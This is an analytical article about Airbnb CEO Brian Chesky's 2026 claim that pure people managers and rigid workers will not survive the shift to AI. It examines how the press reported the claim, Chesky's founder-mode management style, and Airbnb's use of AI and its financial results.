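# Brian Chesky's claim that pure people managers and rigid workers will not survive AI

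## What Chesky said, and when

In May 2026 Brian Chesky, the co-founder and chief executive of the short-term rental company Airbnb, said that two types of people will not make the shift to artificial intelligence (AI): managers who only manage people, and anyone who is rigid and does not want to change. He was speaking on Invest Like the Best, a podcast hosted by Patrick O'Shaughnessy. Technology companies were already arguing over how many managers they need once software does more of the work, and what happens to employees who do not take to that software.

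Chesky made the remarks in an interview, Invest Like the Best's *Brian Chesky* (2026), which came out on 5 May 2026 as episode 470 and runs for 75 minutes. They fall in a four-minute section that Invest Like the Best's chapter list titles "The End of Pure People Managers". Fortune magazine picked them up on 7 May, when Burleigh (2026), in *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky warns two types of people won’t survive*, wrote that Chesky had spoken "recently". On 25 October Fortune ran nearly the same article under the same headline, with the same remarks from May about managers and rigid workers. Burleigh had changed "recently" to "earlier this year" and updated Airbnb's value from $84.4 billion to $103 billion.

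Other outlets followed within a day. EconoTimes' *Airbnb CEO Says Jobs Limited to Managing People Have No Future Value* (2026) also came out on 25 October and correctly dated the remarks to the 5 May episode. On 26 October, IBTimes UK's *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky Warns 2 Types of Workers 'Will Not Survive'* (2026) opened by reporting that Chesky "has warned" of two types of workers at growing risk. Readers that week could easily have thought the remarks were new, though they were nearly six months old.

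Chesky's sentence about two types of people comes from the May interview, but he discussed related topics later. In August he argued that companies should move more like startups in the age of AI (Glodek, 2026, *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky says AI writes 60% of its code*). In November, on another podcast, he described an earlier overhaul of Airbnb's management.

### The workplace terms

A people manager's job includes supervising other employees. An individual contributor (IC), such as a programmer or designer, produces work directly and supervises nobody. Chesky uses "manager IC" for a manager who also does some of the team's work, which others call a player-coach. He calls a manager who does none of that work a "pure people manager".

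A manager's direct reports are the employees who answer to that manager with nobody in between, and the number of them is the manager's span of control. In August 2025, Chesky said that he treated roughly 50 employees as direct reports, weighing in on whom to hire, fire and promote, according to Sataua (2026), in *Brian Chesky embraced ‘founder mode.’ Almost his entire executive team left*. Many of the 50 presumably had another boss on paper.

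A management layer is one level of the reporting chain between the chief executive and the front line. A company needs fewer layers when each manager has more direct reports. In a company of 7,000 people, the size Chesky used in a thought experiment on the podcast, four layers are needed if every manager has eight direct reports, but only two if every manager has twenty. Having more direct reports also means spending more time in one-on-ones, which are recurring private meetings between a manager and one direct report. Meeting each person for half an hour a week takes four hours with eight people and ten hours with twenty. So a chief executive who wants fewer layers has a reason to dislike one-on-ones even without AI.

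An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In an example quoted by the business news site Quartz, Chesky said that one engineer can now start and supervise agents on work that might once have needed a team of 20 engineers.

### The argument in the order he made it

Fortune is the better source for Chesky's exact words. A long third-party transcript on the website Versolexis gives their order and context, but its wording differs slightly from what reporters wrote down.

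Chesky described founder mode, the investor Paul Graham's name for a leader staying in the details of a large company instead of delegating them to professional managers. He said this had meant something like 35 hours of meetings, because he could get information no other way. He expected AI to give him almost all of it on demand, so that he would need fewer meetings and far fewer management layers. He cited an old saying that the Catholic Church has lasted 2,000 years with only four layers, and asked why every other company has seven, eight or nine. He also raised the idea of managing all 7,000 people with no layers, but dismissed it as extreme.

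Chesky then said, as Burleigh quotes him, "I don't think people managers will have any value in the future." He explained that he meant people who only manage people. Everyone else in charge of a team, he said, would have to become a "hybrid people manager" or "manager IC".

O'Shaughnessy asked whether that meant some contact with reality, such as something a customer ends up seeing. Chesky agreed. He said that even engineering managers need to code, and that managers in other fields need to do their field's equivalent. He gave the example of a lawyer in charge of other lawyers, who has to read the case law and get involved.

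Chesky next said that a manager cannot be the staff's therapist and spend the day in meetings and one-on-ones. *Is Your Job in Danger?* (Shibu, 2026), published in the magazine Entrepreneur, highlights his line "People who have lots of recurring one-on-ones are not going to survive". He objected to managers who wait for people to bring a problem and then offer help, like a mentor or a professor, without knowing the work behind it. He had nothing against personal relations as such. In the Versolexis transcript, he recommends a check-in and a dinner with each direct report a couple of times a year, and adds that this is not a day-to-day thing. Burleigh summarized this as advice to have "routine check-ins", which sounds much more like the habit Chesky was criticizing.

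Chesky generalised only after all this. He said that many people will survive the age of AI, but two types will not. He named the first, pure people managers, and then digressed to design, where he finds it crazy that some heads of design manage only the designers. He cited Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, as someone who both designed and led people. He then named both types in the sentence that Fortune quoted, saying that neither pure people managers nor those who are "rigid and don't want to change and evolve" would make the shift to AI.

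Chesky gave much more support for the half of that sentence about managers than for the half about rigid people. He had spent several minutes on managers, giving reasons and cases from engineering, law and design. He gave rigid people one clause, and did not name a job in which they are common or describe anything a rigid person does or refuses to do.

He reassured them that people with a growth mindset, meaning the belief that they can learn new abilities, would manage, because the companies that make AI tools have an economic incentive to make them simple enough for everyone. He was predicting how easy the tools would become. Of the tools available in May 2026, he mentioned Claude Code and Cursor, both for writing software with AI, and said that an average person would not find them very intuitive. Burleigh reported him as saying that the tools are incredibly easy to master, which turns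 his prediction into a claim about the present. The difference matters for an employee who struggles with the tools today, because by Chesky's own account part of the difficulty comes from the tools, and struggling with them does not prove that the employee is rigid.

About fifteen minutes later, Chesky said a third group would not survive either: chief executives who are risk-averse and want to proceed in small steps. Neither Burleigh nor Shibu mentioned this group. He said founder mode will be the only way to operate in the age of AI, though professional chief executives who did not found their companies can still adopt it. The third group looks like the chief executive version of the rigid employee. Headlines mentioned only two groups partly because reporters stopped before he got to the third.

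### The earnings call on 7 May

Two days after the podcast, on the afternoon of the day Fortune published its first article, Chesky took questions from stock analysts about Airbnb's first quarter. Ronald Josey of Citigroup brought up the podcast and asked how Airbnb was organising its teams for AI. In the official transcript of Airbnb's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Chesky's answer is noticeably milder than his remarks on the podcast.

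Chesky told Josey that AI was only just beginning to change how people do their jobs. He said it speeds everything up and requires everyone to be more hands-on and adaptable. He did not think there would be "as much of a role for pure people managers", whom he also called "30,000-feet hands-off managers". He said it was "way too early to say" how this would affect the structure of Airbnb's teams.

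Chesky said on the podcast that these managers would have no value at all, but on the call he said they would have a smaller role, which implies that some would remain. He no longer singled out rigid employees and instead called for everybody to be adaptable. His second phrase for the managers also describes them slightly differently. Someone who watches from 30,000 feet lacks detail, whereas someone who only manages people lacks work of their own, and could in principle know every detail of a project without producing any part of it.

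The setting probably accounts for some of the mildness. Airbnb's head of investor relations had opened the call by warning that forward-looking statements carry risks and uncertainties, and shareholders who hear a chief executive call a class of managers worthless are likely to ask how many he employs. But "way too early to say" was consistent with the podcast, where Chesky had said that Airbnb was still working out how to redesign itself. He wanted first to get people using AI tools, then to see how each job changed, and only after that to rebuild the organisation. On both days he was sure about the kind of manager he wanted but had not settled on an organisation chart.

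### Where the press went further

Quartz's report on the call made Chesky's answer harsher. It said Airbnb has "no tolerance" for pure people managers and that managers unwilling to do hands-on technical work have "no place at the company". Chesky used neither phrase in his answer to Josey. Quartz also changed "30,000-feet" managers, meaning those who oversee the work from a distance, to "30,000 hands-off managers", which reads like a headcount and would be several times Airbnb's entire staff. The report adds that questions about layoffs of managers went unanswered. Josey had asked how the company is organised, and Chesky declined to give a definite answer.

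In Entrepreneur, Shibu wrote that according to Chesky "one entire layer of corporate hierarchy will soon disappear", and identified the layer as middle management. Chesky did predict fewer layers, but he did not say which ones would go or that they would go soon. A middle manager is anyone who reports to another manager and has managers or staff below, whether or not they also code or read case law. Pure people managers can work at any level, and the ones Chesky complained about most were heads of design, who sit well above the middle.

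Shibu also credited Chesky with the argument that AI tools can increasingly handle the coordinating that managers do. Chesky did not argue this in the passage on managers. His closest remark came earlier, when he said AI would give him information on demand, but he was talking about his own meetings as chief executive. Other companies were connecting AI and managers more directly, which may explain why the arguments were confused. Shibu's article also covers the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which had announced the end of its own "pure managers" that same week.

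The trade publication HRD published almost the same article in two national editions under different headlines. The American headline was *Airbnb CEO says pure people managers have no future*. The Australian one was *Airbnb CEO says people managers have no future*, with a line underneath about his "blunt verdict on middle management". Without "pure", the claim covers everyone who supervises anybody, though Chesky's own most quotable sentence also omits the word, and he corrects it immediately afterwards. *Airbnb CEO Says ‘Pure People Managers’ May Not Survive the AI Era*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, softens the claim with a "may" that Chesky had not used.

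The coverage changed the second type, rigid workers, more than the first. Chesky said "rigid". Fortune's headline has "workers who resist change", which is close, and HRD has people who refuse to adapt. By October, IBTimes UK was writing of "employees who resist AI". There is some basis for reading "rigid" as resistant to AI, since Chesky was talking about a shift to AI and went straight on to discuss the tools. Burleigh strengthened that reading by setting Chesky's remark beside one from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said in 2025 that people will lose their jobs to someone who uses AI.

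Still, being rigid is different from resisting AI. An employee who uses a chatbot every day but refuses any change of role is rigid in Chesky's sense, but does not resist AI. Another employee might decline to use an AI tool for a particular task after finding that it makes mistakes, yet be willing to change in other ways. That employee could be said to resist AI, but is not rigid in Chesky's sense. Chesky's other remarks suggest that change is his theme. In an interview with the television channel CNBC earlier in the year, which Burleigh also quotes, he said that AI means everyone changes and that those who do not will be disrupted, though he was speaking mainly of companies.

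### What "survive" could mean

Chesky never specified what not surviving would mean for these two groups. He might have meant that they will lose their current jobs, become unemployable, or keep a job but lose standing in it.

Most of what Chesky said about managers fits the reading that their job as they now do it will end. He said every manager will have to become a hybrid, which makes sense only if managers can become hybrids. On the earnings call, he said many of Airbnb's design and engineering managers were going back to coding or using Claude Code, and he still called them managers. His phrase about there not being as much of a role also concerns positions more than the people who hold them.

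Chesky's remarks don't imply that a pure people manager who loses that job couldn't find another, for instance as an IC. If he is right about rigid people, they would be worse off, because they would have the same problem in their next job. This gives some support to the stronger reading of "survive" in their case. Even so, he made the outcome depend on mindset, which he evidently thinks people can change.

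Chesky's phrase "any value" comes closest to a claim about standing, because it devalues leadership practised as a full-time skill without other work. But a hybrid manager still has a team, and Chesky did not mention demotions or pay cuts for managers who make the change.

Chesky was not forecasting a smaller workforce, at least at Airbnb. Skift's *Airbnb’s Chesky on AI Cutting Jobs* reported that when CNBC asked whether AI had changed his hiring plans, he answered "Not as much as I thought". He explained that a given job needs fewer people with AI, but AI also makes the business grow faster, and the two effects roughly cancel out. This is consistent with what he said on the podcast, because a company can keep its headcount steady and still have no place for a certain kind of manager. Total employment at Airbnb therefore will not show whether he was right.

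The claim is also hard to test because Chesky gave no number and no date beyond "the future". Worse, both types are defined so that anyone who adapts stops fitting them. A pure people manager who starts to code is no longer one, and a rigid person who changes was perhaps never rigid. Taken strictly, the statement that people who do not want to change will not make the shift is close to true by definition. But evidence can count for or against his account of what the shift involves, which is that managers have to do some of the team's work themselves, that a calendar full of one-on-ones is a poor way to lead, and that companies can run on far fewer layers than they have now.

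## Founder mode and how Airbnb is run

All three ideas come from how Chesky has run Airbnb since 2020, when AI tools wrote little of any company's software. He changed his methods because he thought he had lost control of the company.

In the Versolexis transcript, Chesky remembers the 2010s as a rocket ship ride. By 2019 Airbnb had about 7,000 employees, and he didn't know what any of them were doing. He felt as if he were in a car without a steering wheel, because when he said to turn left, the company went right. Late that year he dreamt that he had returned after ten years away to find that somebody had turned Airbnb into a political bureaucracy, and then he realised he had been in charge the whole time.

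Chesky concluded that he had deferred too much by following the usual advice to hire experienced executives, trust their judgement and give them room. According to Sataua, he said on the podcast *How I Built This* in November 2026 that he usually gave way when his intuition conflicted with their experience, and that this was usually a mistake. An executive would pursue a plan for two years and then leave, and Chesky might spend five or ten years correcting it. In May he had estimated the repair work at about four years. This account rests on Chesky's own recollections, and most of the colleagues he describes have left.

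Around the start of the pandemic, Chesky hired Hiroki Asai, who had been Steve Jobs's creative director at Apple. Asai told him how Jobs had involved himself in every detail of the company after returning in 1997, when it was close to bankruptcy. Chesky never met Jobs, so he learned this model of good management second-hand. Part of it also came from Jony Ive, who, according to Sataua, told him "You manage people through the work". Chesky said nearly the same thing about heads of design six years later.

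Airbnb's staff resisted at first. Then the company lost 80% of its business in eight weeks because of the pandemic (Sataua gives a 72% fall in revenue, presumably over a different period). Chesky says he took control of everything and never let go. For two or three years he reviewed everything the company did, working about 100 hours a week. He also cut management layers, but hasn't said how many there were before or after.

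The first real test of Chesky's method came in an emergency. Many chief executives would have centralised decisions in those weeks, and travel would have recovered eventually no matter who made the decisions.

### How the reviews work

Chesky said that in many large companies, an employee with a proposal needs approval from a boss, then from the boss's boss, and so on up the hierarchy. He replaced this sequence with one meeting that included the employee who had done the work and every manager between that employee and Chesky. Anyone could give an opinion. Chesky usually spoke last and made the final decision, and he estimates that he disagreed with the team about 10% of the time. Each piece of work came back for review on a fixed schedule, which ranged from weekly to quarterly.

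Chesky held no one-on-ones. On the podcast, he said that a chief executive who listens to one person wants to agree with that person before hearing the other side. In a group review, the other side is present. This reason fits his avoidance of one-on-ones better than his complaint about managers acting as therapists, although he didn't make the connection himself.

Managers stay in the chain of command under this system, but they have to discuss the work in front of the person who did it and the chief executive. A manager who knows only how the team is feeling has little to contribute. Pure people managers were therefore at a disadvantage at Airbnb years before anyone there used an AI coding tool. In May Chesky was extending a preference he already had, with AI as a new reason for it.

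The reviews were also supposed to become less frequent. Chesky compares them to golf lessons, in which the instructor watches a pupil's first thousands of swings, before bad habits form, and doesn't need to watch later. He said most founders do the reverse, leaving a new executive alone and stepping in only after things have gone wrong. He told *How I Built This* that he once went through roughly 70 drafts of a press release to establish the standard he expected, after which he could step back. He also said nobody can stay in every detail indefinitely.

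It is unclear how far Chesky has stepped back. Glodek wrote in August 2026 that Chesky now delegates more, but Royle (2026), in *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky says staff call him a ‘control freak’*, reported that Chesky spends three hours a day on recruiting and tells hiring managers to leave if they don't like his input.

### Graham's essay and its critics

The name came later, after Chesky gave a talk in late August 2024 at an event held by Y Combinator, the startup investor and training programme that Graham co-founded and that Airbnb once went through. Graham published his essay "Founder Mode" on 1 September, and Ma (2024) reported on it the same day in *Startup guru Paul Graham eviscerates Silicon Valley’s conventional wisdom about founders*. Graham didn't try to reproduce the talk. He summed up the advice Chesky had received as "hire good people and give them room to do their jobs", according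 to the text of the essay that Dwivedi reposted on the networking site Medial. Graham thought this advice was wrong for founders and that they should stay involved with employees well below their direct reports.

He wrote that most of the founders he spoke to afterwards called the talk the best they had ever heard. Founders were a receptive audience. Handy (2024), in *‘Founder mode’ is missing a key to growth*, describes the typical founder, himself included, as uncomfortable with rules, process and hierarchy. Handy, who runs the software company dbt Labs, had heard a version of the talk before and was ready to like the essay, but he thought it left out something important.

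Other critics complained that Graham never defined "founder mode". The blog post *Founder mode is wishful thinking* (2024) pointed to his prediction about what would happen "once we figure out what it is", and found little in the essay beyond a contrast with "manager mode". This criticism is fair to the essay but applies less to Chesky, whose reviews are specific enough for another company to copy.

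Cantrill (2024), the chief technology officer of the computer maker Oxide, was more sympathetic in *Reflections on Founder Mode*. He called Graham's essay important but read it as being about one mistake, deferring too much to expertise or convention. Founders make many others while raising money, building a product and finding a market for it. Chesky, by his own account, made the mistake Graham describes. A founder who already overrules everyone needs different advice, and might take the essay as permission to carry on. Graham himself predicted that people would misuse the idea.

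The strongest objection to the general claim is survivorship bias. People study Jobs and Chesky because their companies did well, while founders who controlled every detail and failed don't get invited to give talks. Hacklines' *On Founder Mode* (2024) claimed that five founders ruin their companies for every Chesky, and added that there are excellent career executives too. *Flounder Mode* (2024) argued that some companies may be better off in manager mode. The five-to-one ratio is rhetoric, since nobody seems to have counted, including the defenders of founder mode. Glodek notes that founders ran 26 companies in the 2026 Fortune 500, which shows that founders can run very large companies but not how many of the 26 work the way Chesky does, or how many others tried it and failed.

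The criticism Chesky hears most is that he micromanages. According to Royle, he responds that he asks questions and works as a partner, and that telling people what to do is a last resort and a sign that they probably aren't succeeding. Ive told Chesky that Jobs had never felt like a micromanager, but Ive had lunch with Jobs every day and was about as close to him as anyone at Apple, so he may not have had a typical employee's view. Chesky admits that some of his staff probably call him a control freak.

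In the same answer, Chesky set a limit he had left out in May. He said he works this way only in areas where he thinks he can add value, such as product, marketing and operations, and not with his chief accounting officer or a tax attorney. This is sensible, and it means he himself manages some people whose work he doesn't do.

### The executives who left

Chesky said on *How I Built This* that "almost the entire exec team" eventually left or didn't want to work for him. He gave no number and didn't distinguish executives who quit over his methods from those who would have left anyway during a crisis. He wanted ten people who would serve on his executive team and see whether his way produced results, and wasn't trying to win everybody over. He began hiring people who had worked for Jobs or for Jeff Bezos at Amazon, because they already understood the approach and needed less convincing.

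He had described how staff reacted during the same period on *Invest Like the Best*. He said the first attempt at founder mode caused "giant revolts" because everyone thought he was micromanaging them. He said everyone hated it at first and loved it by the end, but added that the people who hated it had left, "so maybe there's selection bias".

There is almost certainly a selection effect, and the hiring adds to it. Unhappy executives left, and Chesky filled at least some of their places with people he chose because they were used to working for someone like him. A team chosen this way would be content under nearly any system. Other companies therefore can't use its contentment to predict what would happen if they imposed founder mode on their existing managers, except that they should expect to lose many of them.

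Chesky does have an argument that selection wouldn't explain away, which is that power in a company isn't zero-sum. He says nobody at Airbnb felt in control in 2019, including the executives who supposedly had autonomy, and that a chief executive who has control can give some of it to others. The people who stayed may well have felt that way, but someone would have to ask those who left whether they had felt powerless before 2020 or only afterwards.

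### "AI founder mode"

Chesky told O'Shaughnessy that the next version would be "even more intense", but that he wasn't ready to describe it because he was in the middle of it. Besides getting information on demand and having fewer layers, he expects one main change, which is to replace much of the live, in-person reviewing with asynchronous work, in which people read and respond at different times. He thinks this will suit Airbnb because its staff are fairly remote.

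Some of this has started. On the May earnings call, Chesky told analysts that nobody at Airbnb needs to ask a data scientist for figures any more, because everyone has self-service dashboards. By August, Chesky was closely monitoring employees' progress on AI projects and their use of tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for model use, according to Glodek.

Chesky meant founder mode to ease off, partly because reviewing everything took him 100 hours a week. If AI lets him review everything in far less time, he has much less reason to stop, and he hasn't resolved that tension. In August he still said that leaders should start in the details, build trust "and then let go". But an executive who accepted close supervision in 2021 on the understanding that it would end might not enjoy the version that is "even more intense".

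### Project Hawaii

Chesky's other method doesn't depend on AI. Project Hawaii began as a team of 10 or 12 designers, engineers, product people and data scientists, which Airbnb treated as a small startup inside the company. The team worked on one problem, the conversion rate, which is the share of people searching for a place to stay who book one.

The team worked in four stages that Chesky calls crawl, walk, run and fly. They first fixed bugs, then built new features, then rethought the whole booking process, and finally tried to reinvent it. They measured the effect of everything they did. Chesky met with them weekly at first, then every two weeks, then monthly. The team grew to perhaps 50 or 60 people. Airbnb then applied the same model to pricing and to other problems.

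Chesky credits the first team with about $200 million in revenue in its first year and $400 million or $500 million in the next. He went on to give a current rate of over 600 basis points, or 6%, of $134 billion. That would be about $8 billion, and it is hard to know what to make of it. Elsewhere in the interview he put Airbnb's yearly gross sales, meaning everything customers pay, at around $100 billion. On the May earnings call he was more careful and said that the method had brought in "hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue" the year before. (The official transcript prints its name as "Project Y", almost certainly a mishearing of Hawaii.)

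Even the smaller figures may be accurate without measuring the effect of Airbnb's management. A company can work out quite accurately what a new booking page is worth by showing it to half its visitors and comparing the two halves. The comparison doesn't show what the same engineers would have built under an ordinary manager. They were also working on the step where a visitor becomes a paying customer, and at Airbnb's size a small improvement there is worth a great deal however the company organises its teams.

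The method fits Chesky's view of managers, because a team of a dozen people with one problem and frequent access to the chief executive has little need for somebody who only manages. He describes both small teams and AI as ways to remove the layers between a decision-maker and the customer. He said that when an instruction goes down five layers and the answer comes back up through five, they lose information each time.

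Chesky began applying similar thinking to new businesses after a failure. In 2025 Airbnb launched services and experiences, such as guided activities, in 100 cities at once, and by his account they didn't work right away. He now tries a new business in one city, then in ten, then more widely, and 10 to 20 pilots were under way in May. He presents this as a lesson from the failure, and it seems a good one. But the launch came about five years into founder mode, so having a chief executive involved in the details didn't prevent an expensive and rather basic mistake.

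### What Airbnb has done with AI

Chesky said on the May call that AI was writing nearly 60% of the code Airbnb's engineers produce, which the company estimates is about twice the industry average. Glodek reported the same figure in August. Chesky has also told investors that AI cut the time from concept to launch by as much as 60%. 凤凰网's *Airbnb三季度营收49亿美元同比增19%，新增120亿美元回购授权* (2026) reports that Airbnb released more than 50 products and features in the third quarter, nearly 70% more than a year earlier. The company partly credits AI for the faster pace, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Airbnb accélère sa croissance et renforce ses investissements dans l’IA* (2026). The count gives minor features and new businesses equal weight, but an increase of that size is probably real.

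The savings are easiest to see in customer service. Airbnb's AI assistant resolved about a third of issues without a human agent in the last quarter of 2025, over 40% in the first quarter of 2026 and 45% in the second, then about 40% in the third. Airbnb may have been rounding, or the summer peak may have brought harder cases. The cost of support per booking still fell from a year earlier, by about 10% in the first quarter, 16% in the second, according to StatementDog's *Airbnb, Inc. (ABNB) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), and more than 17% in the third.

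Airbnb's workforce has grown. Its annual report lists approximately 8,200 employees at the end of 2025 (Airbnb, 2026). Morningstar's *Airbnb Inc* profile still lists 7,300, next to data for 2024, which suggests growth of about 12% in a year. Some of the press still uses the older number, and Royle's article includes both.

The annual report also counts about 13,000 third-party workers, who handle most customer-service contacts but aren't Airbnb employees. If the AI assistant is replacing anybody, it is probably replacing mostly these workers, and Airbnb's headcount would not show it. According to StatementDog's summary of the second-quarter call, AI has also reduced the company's need to add staff, which wouldn't show up as a job loss either.

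Six months after Chesky said that pure people managers would have no value, there was no public figure for how many Airbnb had. The report's section on employees doesn't break the 8,200 down into managers and individual contributors. Airbnb doesn't appear to have announced any reorganisation of its managers since the May call, and the only change Chesky has described is many of them going back to coding.

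### Where the growth came from

The company has been doing well. Revenue grew 12% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Airbnb's own summary, then 18% in the first quarter of 2026. *Airbnb Q2 2026* (Wahi, 2026) reported 17% growth in the second quarter. In the third, revenue grew 19% to $4.9 billion, which Chesky called the fastest growth in more than three years.

That last remark makes it harder to credit founder mode for Airbnb's faster growth in 2026. Chesky had been running the company this way since 2020, including the slower years before 2026, so founder mode can't by itself explain the change. He told O'Shaughnessy that the share price had been flat because Airbnb did only one thing and had started to saturate its market.

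Ehsan (2026), in *Airbnb Jumps 11% After Hours on Its Fastest Growth*, reports that Airbnb's third-quarter revenue grew 16%, excluding currency movements. Bookings, which Airbnb counts in nights and seats, also rose 16%. But Ellie Mertz, the chief financial officer, said they would have risen about 13% without Reserve Now, Pay Later, a feature that lets guests book without paying upfront. Some of those bookings will be cancelled, and the cancellation rate rose from about 16% to about 19%.

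In the first quarter, nights booked grew 9%, and Mertz attributed about 3 percentage points of that growth to the combined effect of that feature, looser cancellation policies and a simpler fee for hosts. Wahi notes that hosts have been unhappy about several of the bigger changes, including the 15.5% fee and the addition of hotels. The football World Cup also took place in the summer, and Airbnb had expected it to bring more guests than any other event in the company's history. Profit is also an unclear measure, because a tax charge $135 million lower than the year before raised third-quarter net income.

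Founder mode deserves some credit for the features. People at Airbnb had to think of Reserve Now, Pay Later and get it built, and Chesky's reviews may have made that quicker. But a travel company with conventional managers can also let customers pay later, and exchange rates don't depend on how a company is managed. Wahi reports that, on the second-quarter call, Chesky himself insisted there was no silver bullet. Airbnb has also used founder mode, small teams and AI tools at the same time, so its totals don't show how much each contributed. Finding that out would require comparing similar companies with different managers, or similar teams within one company.

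### Chesky's AI lab

Chesky also founded and controls an AI lab outside Airbnb, according to *Airbnb can buy into Chesky’s AI lab as revenue grows 19%* (Dina, 2026). Airbnb disclosed the terms of its deal with the lab in its quarterly filing on 5 November. The lab paid Airbnb $7.1 million for some intellectual property and certain expenses. Airbnb can join the lab's future funding rounds and gets a licence to use some of its technology. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Airbnb's chief technology officer, also works for the lab and holds a stake in it. A committee of independent directors approved the deal, and neither man's duties to Airbnb have changed, according to the filing.

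Ali (2026), in *Why Chesky Is Building His AI Lab Outside Airbnb*, sees a contradiction in the project. Chesky had repeatedly told investors that Airbnb wouldn't train its own models, and then set up a separate company to do it with his own money and outside investors', though Dina cites a report that he has so far paid for it alone. In Ali's view, he wanted to make an expensive bet where stock market investors couldn't see it. Airbnb's option to invest in the company makes the bet partly visible to them again.

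Chesky therefore stands to gain if people believe that AI will remake companies. This interest is only loosely linked to his claim about managers, because the filing doesn't specify what the lab is building, and nothing suggests that it will sell software to replace managers. He has a more direct interest in founder mode itself. It is his own style, he lost most of an executive team over it, and he sits on the board of Y Combinator, which makes its money by backing founders. He mentioned that seat on the podcast. The plan for the lab came out about three weeks after the May earnings call, so neither the podcast's first listeners nor the analysts could take it into account.

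## What a pure people manager is, and how many there are

Chesky uses "pure people manager" to mean a manager who does none of the team's own work. Whether a given manager fits depends on what counts as the work, which Chesky never specified.

"Pure people manager" describes how managers spend the day, not their rank or how closely they supervise their staff. A regional sales manager who reports to a national head and oversees four branch managers is a middle manager, but is also a player-coach if they still look after the biggest customer.

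### What managers do

American regulators have had to separate managing from other work, because employees whose main duty is management can lose the right to overtime pay. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 541.102 Management* covers interviewing, selecting and training employees, as well as pay, appraisals, complaints, discipline and budgets. It also includes planning the work, choosing the techniques and dividing the work among the staff.

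Chesky draws the line elsewhere. In the Versolexis transcript he says "you don't manage the people, you manage the work". For him, planning a project and choosing how to do it seem to belong to the work, though the regulators treat both as management. His remarks on a manager's main tasks come out roughly like this:

| Task | What Chesky has said | Does he count it as the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on information | Each layer loses some of it, and AI should supply it on demand | No |
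| Setting priorities | He does this in group reviews and makes the final decision | Yes |
| Assigning work | Nothing specific | Probably, as part of managing the work |
| Judging performance | Leaders should look closely at what people produce | Yes, when the manager examines the work itself |
| Hiring and dismissing | Hiring is his most important job; he used to dismiss people too late, for fear of hurting them | He treats hiring as an alternative to managing |
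| Developing people | Leaders should teach closely at first, like a golf instructor | Yes, but not general mentoring |
| Settling conflicts | Leaders should hear both sides in a group and not act as therapists | Only when the conflict is about the work |

Almost everything in the table has some value to Chesky. A manager who did all of it except pass on messages and listen to personal troubles would count as a full-time manager under the overtime rules, yet would be close to what Chesky wants.

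In *How Managers Impact Team Productivity*, the polling company Gallup concludes from its surveys that managers once decided how all the work got done, but successful managers today more often act as facilitators or coaches who coordinate it. Chesky wants something closer to the older kind. Gallup sells services for developing managers into coaches, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

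### Hard cases

For a director with four managers below, Chesky presumably takes the team's own work to mean what people further down produce, since the four managers spend their days managing. In one of Chesky's reviews, the director would have to discuss that work in front of the people who produced it.

Directors may also have work of their own. McKinsey's *How to identify the right ‘spans of control’ for your organization* gives the example of a senior vice president of finance, who may do a lot of individual work on problems with no clear guidelines, while experienced vice presidents need little supervision. Because this work is separate from the teams' work, it could easily leave the director knowing less about what the four teams are doing.

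A hospital ward manager who no longer nurses is a harder case for Chesky's claim. After patients were neglected at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust in England, a public inquiry led by Robert Francis recommended in 2013 that ward managers should normally supervise and oversee patients' care plans, without a place on the nursing rota. The nurses' union RCN quotes the recommendation as saying they should "not be office-bound or expected to double up".

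Regan and Kehoe (2019), in *Progress on the introduction of supervisory ward manager roles*, cite a 2012 survey of 50 hospital trusts, done shortly before the inquiry reported. Ten trusts had taken ward managers off the rota completely, 37 had done so for part of the time, and three had not done so at all. Where hospitals made the change, ward managers had time for appraisals, audits, complaints and teaching, and the union reported fewer medication errors and less staff sickness. The evidence is thin, since Regan and Kehoe found only six papers, many of them anecdotal. Still, a manager who reads the care plans and watches the nurses at work has plenty of what Chesky calls context. Many ward managers also have too many direct reports to do much nursing, even if they wanted to. Ellrich wrote in *How to Reduce Spans of Control in Nursing* that spans of more than 40 direct reports had become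 common.

In McKinsey's description, the leader of a call-centre team spends nearly all day managing and typically takes only the calls that operators escalate. Those calls are probably the hardest the team gets, so the team leader isn't a pure people manager. But Chesky didn't say how much of the team's work a manager must do to avoid that label. If two escalated calls a day are enough, almost any manager could avoid it with very little effort.

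Chesky would probably accept a head of legal who reads every important brief but writes none, because the lawyer in his example only has to read the case law and get involved. But he said that even the managers need to code, so a head of engineering who only reads the important code would not satisfy him.

Jony Ive, whom Chesky holds up as a model, fits well at first. iMore's *The New Yorker goes behind the scenes with Apple's Jony Ive* quotes a profile in which Ive places himself between being the source of all the team's creativity and only assessing his colleagues' proposals. The big ideas were often his, he had an opinion about every detail, and the team met two or three times a week.

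But that same year, 2015, Apple split Ive's job. MacRumors (2015) published a memo in which Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, wrote that Ive would be "focusing entirely on current design projects, new ideas and future initiatives". Two vice presidents, Richard Howarth and Alan Dye, would take over daily management of the design teams. Ive resumed daily management in December 2017, according to Reuters' *Apple Chief Designer Jony Ive Expands Role* (2017). So Ive, Chesky's model of a hybrid manager, left daily management to others for more than two years.

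The reversal may mean that the split had worked badly, or only that Ive had more time once he had less work to do on Apple's new campus. Either way, Howarth and Dye were design executives, so Apple hadn't put its designers under people who knew only how to manage.

### Chesky's three hours a day

Chesky himself is hard to classify. On the podcast in May, he said that he probably spends two or three hours a day on recruiting, that his first and last calls of the day are to the recruiting team, and that he is the co-hiring manager for the top 200 people at Airbnb. By September, his estimate was three hours. Royle (2026), in *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky spends 3 hours a day recruiting*, quotes him as saying that he and his executives choose their subordinates together because an executive who retires is naturally succeeded by somebody from the level below, and he wants that person to share his philosophy.

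Interviewing and selecting employees are the first two items on the regulators' list of management tasks. Chesky's three hours of hiring would be nearly a third of a ten-hour day. He told Time magazine, Royle's source, that hiring used to take less than 10% of his job, so this part of his people management has grown substantially. Twice a year he also gathers the top 100 people to review Airbnb's plans, partly to see how good those people are.

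Chesky avoids the difficulty by separating hiring from managing. He says a leader can spend time on "One or the other", because really good people manage themselves. This distinction is mostly a choice of words. The way he recruits is a better defence. He finds an advertisement he likes and then finds out who made it, so he is at least judging people by their work. But a manager lower down who spent three hours a day on interviews would have trouble persuading him that this counted as hands-on work like coding.

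This means managing people is a large part of what Chesky considers doing his job well. He is not a pure people manager, though, because he also reviews products, marketing and much else in detail.

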